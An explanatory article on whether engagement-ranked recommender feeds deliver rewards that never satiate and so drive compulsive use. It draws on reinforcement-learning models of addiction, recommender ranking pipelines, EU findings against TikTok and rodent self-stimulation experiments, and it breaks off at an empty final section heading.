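# Non-satiating reward signals and compulsive engagement with recommender systems

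## What are satiation, compulsive use and an engagement-ranked feed?

A reward signal is whatever a human, animal or machine learner uses to strengthen the behaviour that came before it. Most rewards become less appealing for a while as a person gets more of them. Someone who has just eaten a large lunch, for example, does not want another. A meal also ends, whereas the feed on TikTok or LinkedIn always has another post or video below, selected by software that predicts what the person will watch, like or comment on. Regulators and some researchers argue that feeds of this kind supply a reward that never becomes less appealing, and that people come to use them compulsively as a result.

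An endless supply does not by itself prevent satiation, though, since people still get full and leave all-you-can-eat restaurants. An endless feed lacks stopping cues, which are natural breaks, such as the end of a page or an episode, that prompt a person to decide whether to go on. But people can stop without them. The argument therefore depends on what happens in the user as well as on the feed, and it uses several terms that psychologists define more narrowly than everyday speech does.

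### Satiation, habituation and tolerance

In *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety*, Stevenson, Francis and colleagues (2023) measured how lunch affects appetite. Forty-eight students looked at snacks such as Pringles and small Oreos and rated how much they would like to eat each one on a 120-point scale. They then ate a small piece of each and rated how much they liked it. After a lunch of lasagne and ice cream, they repeated both steps. Hunger fell from 77 to 22. When no smell or taste interfered with the ratings, desire to eat the snacks fell from 75 to 47, and liking for their taste fell from 84 to 64.

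Satiation is a temporary fall in a reward's value as a person consumes more of it. The value recovers after a pause. Nutrition researchers often divide satiation further. *Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation* uses "satiation" for the process that ends a meal and "satiety" for the fullness that delays the next one. For a feed, satiation in this narrower sense would lead a person to close the app, and satiety would keep them away from it for some hours.

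Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. It can look like satiation, but it doesn't depend on getting full. Even plants habituate. The leaflets of *Mimosa* close when touched, but after enough touches they reopen and stay open, as *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes. Responses to rewards can weaken in the same way. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) reports that animals will work to switch on a light, but their effort drops markedly within a single session, even though light can't make them full. For food and water, where either satiation or habituation could explain the decline, the same review gives two tests to separate them. If effort recovers when the experimenter changes the reward slightly, or if an unrelated novel event revives effort for the old reward, then fullness can't have been the whole cause. For example,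 people eat more when they watch television during a meal.

This matters for feeds because watching videos involves no digestion. Any fading of the reward during an hour of scrolling is therefore probably due in large part to habituation, which variety reverses. On the other hand, Lloyd and colleagues argue that weak sensory and social rewards, including smiles and praise, habituate faster than food does. If they are right, the reward of a "like" from a stranger naturally wears off quickly, and a feed would have to counteract that.

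The argument about feeds depends on a non-satiating reward signal, meaning one whose effect on behaviour does not fall with repeated receipt, whether through fullness or habituation. *Nicotine Acutely Enhances Reinforcement from Non-Drug Rewards in Humans* uses "non-satiating" in a much weaker sense, for any reward that is not biologically necessary, and explains that such rewards lose effect with each presentation. Music is non-satiating in that weaker sense, but it can still bore a listener in ten minutes.

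Tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect, as when a drug floods the brain's receptors and the nervous system becomes less sensitive in response. Unlike satiation, which leads a diner to stop eating, tolerance may lead a drinker to drink more. Rising use over months therefore can't show by itself that a reward has kept its strength, since users may be consuming more to make up for a weaker reward.

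### What a reward teaches

Learning theorists care more about how a reward changes later behaviour than about how pleasant it is. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) distinguishes the pleasure of a reward from reinforcement, which is any mechanism that makes an agent more likely to repeat an action. The standard account of reinforcement is based on prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

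Redish's illustration is a soda machine. A customer who pays for one can and gets two has a positive prediction error and will be readier to use the machine next time; a customer who gets nothing has a negative one and will be less ready. A customer who gets exactly the can they paid for has an error of zero. There is nothing left to learn, but the soda tastes just as good. In the simplest form of the theory, which ignores delays and later consequences, the learner updates its expectation V after each reward R by the rule

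V ← V + η(R − V)

where η, the learning rate, is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose a soda is worth 10, the customer begins by expecting nothing, and η is one half. The expectation goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, while the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The soda is worth 10 throughout.

Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, behave much like the error term. They fire when a reward is better than predicted and, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, don't respond to a fully predicted reward. A learner therefore stops learning from an ordinary reward once it can predict it, even if it still enjoys the reward. Redish has proposed that addictive drugs are an exception because they produce the dopamine signal chemically, so the error never reaches zero.

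### Wanting, habit and compulsion

The students in the lunch experiment gave two ratings for each snack because wanting and liking are separate quantities. Wanting is the motivation to obtain a reward, and liking is the pleasure felt on having it. Lunch cut wanting by 38% and liking by 23%. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a far wider gap in rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never ate voluntarily, yet they made the usual facial expressions of pleasure when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. In a ten-year study of drinkers cited in the same review, wanting instead rose among those who developed alcohol use disorder, while liking stayed high and stable. A person who keeps opening an app they say they no longer much enjoy may therefore be describing their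 experience accurately.

Cues can also revive wanting in someone who has had enough, so satiation does not guarantee that a person stops. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* notes that cues for M&Ms lead people to eat more of them even after eating them to satiety.

A habit is behaviour that familiar cues trigger and that a person repeats with little regard to its current reward. The usual test is devaluation, in which experimenters make the reward less valuable and see whether the effort spent on it falls. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* explains that experimenters typically do this with rodents by letting the animal eat its fill of the food or by teaching it an aversion to that food. If a full rat keeps pressing the lever as before, researchers class the pressing as habitual. Robinson and Berridge object that this defines habit by what it lacks, and that a rat might also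 persist because a cue makes it want the food intensely. Experimenters have also found it hard to induce habits in people in the laboratory, according to *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis on alcoholism.

The test uses satiation to detect habit, because habitual behaviour can continue after the reward has lost its value. People can therefore keep checking their phones for new posts out of habit, even if the feed's rewards do satiate.

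Compulsive use is use that is hard to stop and continues against the person's own goals or despite harm. Heavy use alone does not qualify. Someone who watches three hours of cooking videos every evening, enjoys them and has nothing they would rather do is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. A person who watches for forty minutes in bed may be a compulsive user if they had resolved each night that week to go straight to sleep. They at least have a self-control problem, which is a gap between what someone does in the moment and what they would choose in advance.

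How strong the compulsion must be is a matter of dispute. Laboratory researchers often look for animals that keep seeking a drug when doing so brings punishment, but *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* points out that an animal might accept the punishment simply because it values the drug very highly. Robinson and Berridge start from Aristotle's example of a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to his own movement, and concede that addiction is hardly ever like that. People with addictions resist at times and respond to incentives. They propose the weaker idea of a "motivational compulsion", an urge that a person may defeat on many occasions but that prevails over a long enough run of temptations. This is the more useful standard for feeds, where nobody supposes that the thumb moves by itself. (Whether such use deserves the name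 "addiction" is a further question.)

### How software makes a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large stock, and a feed is the continuing sequence of items it shows. Details vary between companies, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a general outline. The system begins with everything it could display and removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then picks out plausible candidates. *Recommended Selves* (2026), drawing on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, says this step reduces potentially millions of items to about 500. A slower model ranks these, usually by how likely the user is to engage with each, and the system may adjust the order for secondary purposes.

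Engagement here means recorded behaviour: viewing time, likes, comments, return visits. LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members, shows how this works in practice. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe the following steps:

1. The system retrieves candidate posts from several sources.
2. A model estimates the probability of each action the member might take on each post, including a like, a comment, a share, and a "long dwell", which means staying on the post beyond a set time.
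3. The system combines those probabilities, using weights, into one score and sorts the posts by it.
4. It records what the member does, and the company updates the model daily on the new data.

The newest version of the model takes as input up to a thousand posts the member has recently seen and how the member responded to each. In a randomised comparison with its predecessor, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. These are the company's key measures of whether a new ranking model is an improvement.

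Like social media feeds, the Disney+ homepage retrieves candidates and then ranks them. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the homepage's ranking model, lists two predictions for every film or series: an engagement score and the expected length of the engagement.

An engagement-ranked feed involves two learners. The recommender learns from the user's behaviour which items to show, and the user learns from the items whether scrolling is worthwhile. Recorded engagement trains the recommender but not the user, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating their two training signals as one.

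### Three senses of "never saturates"

The claim that a feed's reward never saturates could refer to the signal the user learns from, the user's appetite at a given moment, or the platform's objective.

The teaching signal saturates when prediction error falls to zero, as it does for the soda customer. It would not saturate if items kept turning out better than the user expected, no matter how long the user had been scrolling.

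Appetite is how much the user wants the next item now, and it can change independently of what the user has learned. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* makes this point about hunger: learning models store a value for a cue based on past rewards, but the motivation the cue triggers also depends on the animal's present state. A diner who is too full for dessert still knows that the restaurant is good and may well return another day. Similarly, the customer who has nothing left to learn about the soda machine can still be very thirsty.

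The platform's objective is whatever the company tunes its feed to increase. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, platforms tune for session length, engagement and return visits per day because they sell attention to advertisers. An objective that adds up minutes never saturates, in the sense that the sixtieth minute earns as much credit as the first.

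A platform may count every extra minute of use as a gain, but we can't infer anything about the user from this. A restaurant that charges by the plate earns as much from the tenth plate as from the first, yet its customers still get full. Similarly, a user may stop and go to bed even though the platform would count another minute as a gain.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) presents a mathematical model in which a recommender tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The user tires of each kind of item with repetition and recovers when the recommender stops showing it. If every kind is equally rewarding and tires the user in the same way, the best policy is to cycle through them. Total reward then keeps growing even though the user repeatedly satiates on each kind. The model also suggests how an engagement objective might indirectly affect appetite.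 A system that gains from every further minute will favour whatever sequence of items delays the user's leaving, if its stock contains one. Whether it does, and how long the sequence would work, can't be determined from the objective alone, because it depends on how people respond.

### The chain of claims

The most prominent case against feeds comes from the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. In February 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. Its preliminary findings were that certain design features constantly "reward" users with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", and that research shows this may lead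 to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal documents, a review of the scientific literature and interviews with experts. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

In November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, added a complaint about the ranking itself. It said that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time as a basis for recommendations, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, and TikTok again disputes the findings. This complaint about endless exposure to similar content is in some tension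 with the February complaint about a constant supply of new content. Novelty revives a flagging response and repetition dulls it, so a feed could hold people this way only if its items were similar enough to suit the user but different enough not to bore them.

The academic paper *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) also starts from the concern that recommenders which optimise engagement drive compulsive use, and simulates users and recommenders on that basis.

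The argument claims that ranking by engagement creates a reward that does not satiate for the user, and that such a reward causes compulsive use. Either claim could be true without the other. People might never tire of a well-ranked feed yet put it down whenever they had something better to do, in which case the reward would be non-satiating but the use would be heavy rather than compulsive. Or they might tire of it within half an hour and still open it forty times a day against their own intentions, out of habit or to escape a bad mood.

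Evidence for the claim about ranking has to show what happens to a person's response as exposure continues, and preferably what happens when someone changes the ranking. To support the claim about compulsion, evidence has to show that use conflicts with the person's own goals or causes harm they can't easily stop. The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding indicators of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Both indicators measure the amount and timing of use, and habit or simple enjoyment could produce either. Night-time use by minors is still a reasonable concern, and it may well reduce their sleep.

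## What does learning theory predict when a reward signal never saturates?

The best-known mathematical model of a reward signal that never saturates is about cocaine. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) took the standard theory of how animals learn from reward, changed one equation to represent the drug, and worked out how a cocaine user would behave. A feed contains no drug, so the model doesn't apply to it directly. But the model specifies the conditions a reward must meet for its value to keep growing, and experimenters have tested some of its predictions.

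### How learning from an ordinary reward stops

The soda-machine rule, V ← V + η(R − V), covers one action followed at once by one reward. Temporal-difference learning extends it to sequences, such as a rat that sees a light and then gets sugar water. Each situation the learner can be in, or state, has a value V, which is the total future reward the learner expects from that point, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner leaves state S and, after a delay d, enters state S′ and receives a reward R, the prediction error is

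δ = γ^d [R + V(S′)] − V(S)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks delayed rewards. The bracket is what the move turned out to be worth, counting both the reward itself and whatever the new state promises. V(S) is what the learner expected. The learner then corrects its expectation by a fraction η of the error:

V(S) ← V(S) + ηδ

At the start of training the sugar water is a surprise, so the error comes when the rat drinks. As the light gains value, the error on drinking shrinks. But the light still comes on without warning, and the rat's expected reward jumps when it does, so a positive error now occurs at the light. The error has moved from the reward to the earliest cue that reliably predicts it. Recordings from dopamine neurons show the same shift, which is a large part of the case that dopamine carries the error signal.

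If we ignore the delay and anything that happens after the reward, the error is R − V again, as at the soda machine. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the value and the reward. The value reaches 0.995 after 50 visits, and learning nearly stops. With a reward of 10, the value would approach 10 and learning would nearly stop in the same way.

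### A surge that learning can't cancel

To represent a drug that raises dopamine however well the user has learned to expect it, Redish replaced the equation for the error with

δ = max(γ^d [R + V(S′)] − V(S) + D, D)

where D is the size of the drug's dopamine surge and "max" means taking the larger of the two quantities. The error can be bigger than D when the drug is better than expected, but it can never be smaller. Each dose therefore adds at least ηD to the value of whatever led to it.

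In one set of simulations, Redish gave the drug an ordinary reward R of 1 and a surge D of only 0.025. With the learning rate still at 0.1 and delays again ignored, the value changes as follows.

| Visits | Ordinary reward | Surge without the floor | Surge with the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

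For the first 35 visits, the drug looks like a slightly better version of the ordinary reward. On the 36th, its value passes 1, and from then on the user expects more than the drug's ordinary reward delivers. Normally the resulting disappointment would lower the value again, but the floor keeps the error at 0.025, so the value keeps rising by 0.0025 on every visit, without limit.

In the middle column, the surge simply adds to the reward and disappointments count as usual. The error is then 1.025 − V, which reaches zero when V reaches 1.025. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) note in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* that the drug's value in Redish's equation also soon becomes stable without the "max". A dopamine surge on its own therefore acts as a little extra reward, and the runaway growth comes from the assumption that the error can't fall below D.

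The size of the ordinary reward hardly matters by comparison. The value of an ordinary reward of 10 levels off at 10, and the drug with a reward of 1 overtakes it after about 3,640 visits. Even a drug with no ordinary reward would gain 0.0025 in value per visit. In Redish's account of addiction, R makes early use attractive and D gradually makes use compulsive.

### What the simulated user does

In the model, an agent chooses each option in proportion to its value, so it still sometimes chooses an alternative to the drug even though the drug's value can grow without limit. Suppose the alternative is an ordinary reward whose value of 3 the agent has already fully learned. After 100 visits the drug is worth 1.16, and the agent chooses it 28% of the time. After 1,000 visits it is worth 3.41, and the agent chooses it 53% of the time. In Redish's simulations, too, a larger alternative drew agents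 away from the drug, but less effectively after 750 to 1,000 actions than after 250 to 500. He suggests that this may be why treatment programmes that reward people with vouchers have been partly successful, and he expects vouchers to work best early on.

The model also predicts that cost reduces demand for the drug less than demand for natural rewards. When Redish attached a cost of 0.1 to each choice, agents chose the natural reward about 15% less often than when it was free, but the drug only about 8% less often (slopes of −1.5 and −0.8). The gap should widen with experience, since the cost stays the same while the drug's value grows. According to Redish, the economic theory of rational addiction instead implies similar sensitivity to cost for both.

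The most tested prediction concerns blocking. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food, and then the tone and a light are presented together, followed by the same food. The rat learns little about the light. The tone blocks that learning because it already predicts the food, which leaves no error to drive learning. With a drug in place of food, the error should never fall below a positive minimum, D, so the light should gain value even though it adds no information. If Redish is right, blocking should not occur with drugs, and a user would keep acquiring new cues that prompt drug-taking.

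### Tests with cocaine and nicotine

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this test on rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group first learned to associate a tone with the drug, while the other took it without any cue. Both groups then received cocaine with the tone and a light together. In testing, the light was rewarding only for the rats without the earlier tone training. That training had blocked learning about the light, contrary to the prediction.

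Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested the floor more directly in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. For an ordinary learner, the remaining lever should lose value because the dose is smaller than expected. In Redish's model it should gain value, because every dose, however small, produces a positive error. The results did not fit his model. The runaway growth depends entirely on the floor, so this is probably the more damaging of the two findings.

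But cocaine may be the wrong drug for these tests. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that the error signal appears to consist of brief bursts of firing. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine but inhibits the neurons' firing, whereas nicotine strengthens the bursts. Their blocking experiment used 134 rats, some trained with food and some with nicotine infusions. Afterwards the rats could press a lever that switched on the added cue. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about half its presses on that lever. With food, the share was 69% when nothing had blocked the cue and 59% when an earlier cue had, so blocking occurred. With nicotine, the shares were 55% and 57%, which shows no sign of blocking.

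This is weak support for Redish because neither nicotine group pressed for the added cue reliably more than half the time. The rats may have learned nothing about it, in which case there was nothing to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue provide more suggestive evidence. They made 74% of their presses for the added cue, compared with 50% among the least responsive quarter.

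In 2021, Redish argued that such animals are the ones his model describes. In his view, most rats keep the drug at a satisfying level and stop when the drawbacks become too great. Only a minority learn a value for the drug that keeps growing, much as only a minority of people who try a drug become addicted. This is plausible, but seven rats are weak evidence. His view also changes the theory, because whether the signal saturates would then depend on the user as well as the drug.

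The evidence for the general mechanism is stronger than the evidence that it applies to cocaine. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues directly activated dopamine neurons in rats just as a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats learned to associate an added cue with the reward, which blocking would normally have prevented. An artificial dopamine surge can therefore restart learning that had stopped. Evidence also supports Redish's prediction that an experienced user would have one dopamine surge at the cue and another at the drug, although he reports that the two occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation.

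### Keeping the value finite

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug really grows without bound, because the brain compensates for repeated surges of dopamine. He therefore multiplied every R and D by a factor that shrinks with each dose (0.99^n after n doses). With this change, values in his simulations stayed finite and behaviour was much the same.

The worked example shows how both can be true. With the shrinking factor, the drug's value levels off at about 1. But the factor applies to all rewards. After 100 doses it is 0.37, so an ordinary reward that used to be worth 1 is worth 0.37, and the learner gradually lowers its estimate of that reward. The drug's value never falls, because the floor still prevents negative prediction errors, so the drug comes to dominate as other rewards lose value.

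Dezfouli and colleagues objected that this factor has no clear purpose in decision-making, and they proposed a different repair. In their model the learner measures every reward against a baseline B, so that the error for a drug becomes, in simplified notation,

δ = max(R + V(S′) − V(S) + D, D) − B

The baseline, B, is normally the average reward the learner has been getting. Drug use slowly pushes it above that average, and experience with natural rewards slowly brings it back. Once B has risen to the level of D, the floor no longer guarantees a positive error and the drug's value stops growing, then declines somewhat with prolonged use. The repaired model shows blocking with cocaine, which Panlilio and colleagues also found. It also implies that after long drug use, natural rewards lose some value and users become less willing to wait for a larger reward. Neither effect follows from Redish's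 original equations.

The simulated user still becomes compulsive. Dezfouli and colleagues gave it a choice between freezing, which brought a small punishment, and pressing a lever, which brought a severe shock followed by the drug. After limited use the shock deterred it, but after prolonged use it pressed anyway. With a natural reward, the shock kept deterring it however long the training lasted. A reward of limited value can therefore produce behaviour that persists despite punishment, provided its value grows large enough to outweigh the punishment. The size of the drug's effect also matters here, because the simulated user never becomes compulsive when R and D are small enough.

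The repaired model still has the floor, so if the shock comes after the drug instead of before it, the "max" discards the shock and the simulated user presses the lever however severe the punishment. Dezfouli and colleagues doubt that real animals would do this and suggest that a softer rule may have to replace the floor.

### Rewards tied to the body's needs

All these models describe what the user learns over many doses and leave out appetite within a session. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that even cocaine brings a short period of satiety after each injection, which their model can't represent. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* accounts for appetite with a factor κ that scales the motivation a cue triggers. κ is below 1 when the animal is sated and above 1 when it is hungry or sensitised to a drug. A drug with a learned value of 3.4 and a κ of 0.2 would momentarily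 have a motivational value of only 0.68.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build satiation into the definition of reward. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature. The "drive" is the distance between the body's present state H and its set point. If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

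r = drive(H) − drive(H + K)

Suppose someone is four glasses of water short of their set point, the drive is the square of the shortfall, and the reward is the reduction in drive. The first glass lowers the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. The next three are worth 5, 3 and 1. A fifth would overshoot the set point and have a reward of −1, so the person stops. The reward satiates because it depends on reducing the shortfall, which is zero after the fourth glass.

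Keramati and Gutkin also prove that a learner that discounts the future and maximises this kind of reward thereby minimises its total discounted distance from the set point, so seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. For example, getting thirsty on purpose to enjoy a drink produces a net loss, because the loss comes first and the later gain is discounted.

This safeguard can be bypassed. In earlier experiments, thirsty animals worked for water delivered to the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, although both quenched their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates the reward from taste, before the water has had any effect on the body. Saccharin can therefore be rewarding despite having no calories. Keramati and Gutkin represent very palatable food by adding a constant bonus T to the reward. With a bonus of 2, the glasses in the example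 are worth 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and then −1, so the person still stops even though the bonus never shrinks, but after five glasses instead of four.

With a squared drive, the bonus moves the stopping point by T/(2K), which gets larger as the bodily effect K gets smaller. If K were zero, the reward would stay at T no matter how often it was repeated. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory doesn't cover rewards without a corresponding regulatory system, such as social rewards and novelty, and videos change no regulated quantity in any obvious way. It follows only that bodily fullness can't end a scrolling session, though habituation still could. Even for bodily needs, there is no agreed way to observe the drive directly, a problem that *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* raises in connection with salt appetite.

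Set points can also move. *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) attributes escalating cocaine use to such a shift. Each dose satisfies a need for a while, but chronic use shifts the set point, so the user needs more to reach it. In this model, the user takes more each month despite satiating every day.

### What a reward without a drug would have to do

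For Redish's argument to apply to a feed, using it would have to keep producing positive errors that the user's rising expectations couldn't cancel. The feed could do this by continually improving, but to sustain an error of 0.025 at a learning rate of 0.1, the reward would have to rise by 0.0025 on every visit. A feed that began with a reward of 1 would have to be twice as rewarding after 400 visits and three times as rewarding after 800. A recommender may well improve quickly while it learns a new user's preferences, but it seems unlikely to keep up that pace for years.

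Unpredictability alone would not be enough either. If each visit is worth either 0 or 2 with equal probability, the user keeps being surprised, but the good and bad surprises cancel out, so the value stays near 1.

A more promising candidate is a user who learns from good visits and disregards bad ones. Redish describes a drug-free model of gambling that works roughly like this. Its simulated gamblers learn from a win that the game is valuable, but treat a loss as a sign that the situation was different, so the loss doesn't reduce the game's value. A person who blames a dull half hour on opening the app at the wrong time of day would be doing something similar. If bad surprises count for nothing, such a user would overvalue the feed, but its value would stop rising once it reached that of the best visits, 2 in the example. Redish's drug has no such limit because its floor is above zero, so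 even a dose the user fully expected counts as a pleasant surprise, and nothing in an ordinary reward obviously has that effect.

The repaired cocaine model shows, though, that compulsion doesn't require a value that grows for ever, so a feed that fails Redish's test could still produce it. The feed's value would have to outweigh what the user gives up, such as sleep, and the user's appetite for it would have to last long enough within a session to matter. A high share of a person's time would not prove that either condition holds. If an evening's feed is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.25, a learner that is working normally and chooses in proportion to value will pick the feed 80% of the time.

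## Does a reward that does not satiate produce compulsion in animals and drug users?

In the laboratory, the closest thing to a reward that never satiates is a weak electric current delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain. The psychologist James Olds noticed the effect while giving quarter-second pulses through an implanted electrode to a rat wandering in an open field. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). When the animal delivers the current itself, for example by pressing a lever, researchers call the behaviour self-stimulation. It lets them test two things that are hard to separate in people, whether an animal ever gets enough of a reward and whether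 it can stop when pressing no longer delivers the reward or begins to hurt.

### Rats at the pedal

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a small box with a pedal that gave a rat up to half a second of current to the brain. Because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour even with the current off, then five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, they often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up that rate for an hour a day, 15 days in a row.

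Olds then gave rats the pedal for a day or two without a break. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward behaved differently. One with an electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Even a reward that bypasses the senses can therefore satiate, depending on which cells it excites.

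Olds considered whether the pressing might be "some sort of compulsion in a small, confined box", and tested this by making rats run a maze to reach the pedal. On the first run of each day, the rats had not yet received any current, but their average time still fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four because they had learned where the current was and went to get it.

In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next three pulses of current, and the shock to their feet increased until they gave up. Well-fed rats endured far more shock for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. This shows that the well-fed rats wanted the current very much, but not that they were compulsive, because the hungry rats also crossed the grid and nobody would call a hungry animal compulsive for enduring some pain to eat.

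### Mice that didn't tire of the reward but could stop

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, whereas an electric current excites every kind of cell near the electrode. They put a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons of eight mice, in a midbrain region involved in movement and learning. Each lever press gave those neurons five seconds of laser pulses. The mice learned to press for the laser alone, even though they were not hungry, while four control mice without the protein did not.

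To test for satiation, the experimenters ran two one-hour sessions about five minutes apart. The mice pressed as much in the second hour as in the first, so the reward signal did not measurably satiate over that period. However, eight animals are too few to rule out a small decline, and two hours is much less than Olds's 26 hours.

Rossi and colleagues then raised the number of presses needed for each stimulation from one to three and then five. Four mice pressed more, by just enough to keep the number of stimulations the same. When one press was enough again, they went back to their old rate. The researchers suggest that the mice were regulating how much stimulation they got, much as someone might leave the radio on all day without turning it up. The mice would work only so hard for it, and soon pressed less when each stimulation required five more presses than the last.

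When the laser no longer came on, the mice's pressing also dropped at once, faster than it typically does when food stops coming, and it recovered when the laser returned. In another test, the laser came on every ten seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed it by 15 seconds. All four mice in this test pressed less over three sessions. An animal pressing purely out of habit should have been slow to adjust to either change.

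In the last test, four mice could keep the laser on for as long as they held the lever down. Their presses got shorter over six sessions, whereas they should have learned to hold on if the stimulation felt good from moment to moment. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the stimulation wasn't an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong, although it may have produced a delayed one. This is another case in which wanting a reward may be separate from liking it.

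Non-satiation and compulsion are therefore different properties. The mice kept pressing because it produced the reward, and they stopped when it no longer did. One would expect any animal whose reward keeps its value to seek it at a steady, high rate, whether or not the animal can control itself. However, Rossi and colleagues never punished the mice for pressing, so their experiment can't show whether the mice would have continued despite harm.

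### Some animals persist through shocks

In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a neighbouring part of the midbrain. After about two weeks, the researchers began punishing every third stimulation with a half-second foot shock. In the first group of 38 mice, 19 soon cut back and 19 carried on.

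The mice that carried on were no less sensitive to pain than the others, at least on a hot plate. They were also willing to make about as many pokes for a single stimulation when the number required kept rising. But they had poked more often during training, which Yang and colleagues think may be an early sign of habit.

In the mice that persisted despite the shocks, neurons responded less during punishment in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps trigger defensive reactions such as freezing and fleeing. When the experimenters suppressed these neurons with a drug that acted on an engineered receptor, the number of persistent mice in one group of 20 rose from 6 to 16. Exciting the neurons in another group of 24 reduced the number from 12 to 7. That reduction could be due to chance, but the persistent mice in that group did take significantly fewer stimulations under punishment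 when the neurons were excited.

Neither treatment changed how much the mice stimulated themselves when there were no shocks. The reward stayed the same, but a change in a brain region that processes threats more than doubled the number of persistent mice in the first group. A strong reward signal was evidently not enough by itself to make the mice persist.

Cocaine also produces compulsion in a minority of animals, though a smaller one. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, let 35 mice give themselves cocaine in 12 daily five-hour sessions, and then paired every third dose with a shock. Eight mice persisted despite the shocks, and the other 27 cut back sharply. Neither the amount of cocaine a mouse had taken beforehand nor how hard it would work for a dose predicted whether it would persist. Earlier rodent studies had found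 that about 20% persist, which Pascoli and colleagues compare with the one in five human users who eventually meet the criteria for addiction.

They also examined the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, involved in weighing options, to the dorsal striatum, involved in selecting actions. The connections to one type of striatal cell had strengthened in every mouse by the end of training. Those to another type strengthened only during the punished sessions, and only in the mice that persisted. All the mice had taken cocaine for weeks, so the drug alone doesn't explain the second change. That change may be a cause or a result of persistence, though the same laboratory had earlier made mice more or less persistent in self-stimulation by altering the strength of these connections.

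The share of animals that persist can't be compared closely between studies. Both teams used an algorithm that sorts animals by how similar they are to one another. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the share before any treatment ranged from 30% to 50% between groups.

Another objection, raised earlier, is that an animal may accept a shock simply because it values the drug highly. The mouse studies count against this as a full explanation, since the persistent mice weren't willing to work harder for the reward. But it may be part of the explanation for heroin. In *Role of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus in heroin self-administration*, the rats that would work hardest for the drug were also more resistant to shock.

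### What a second lever does

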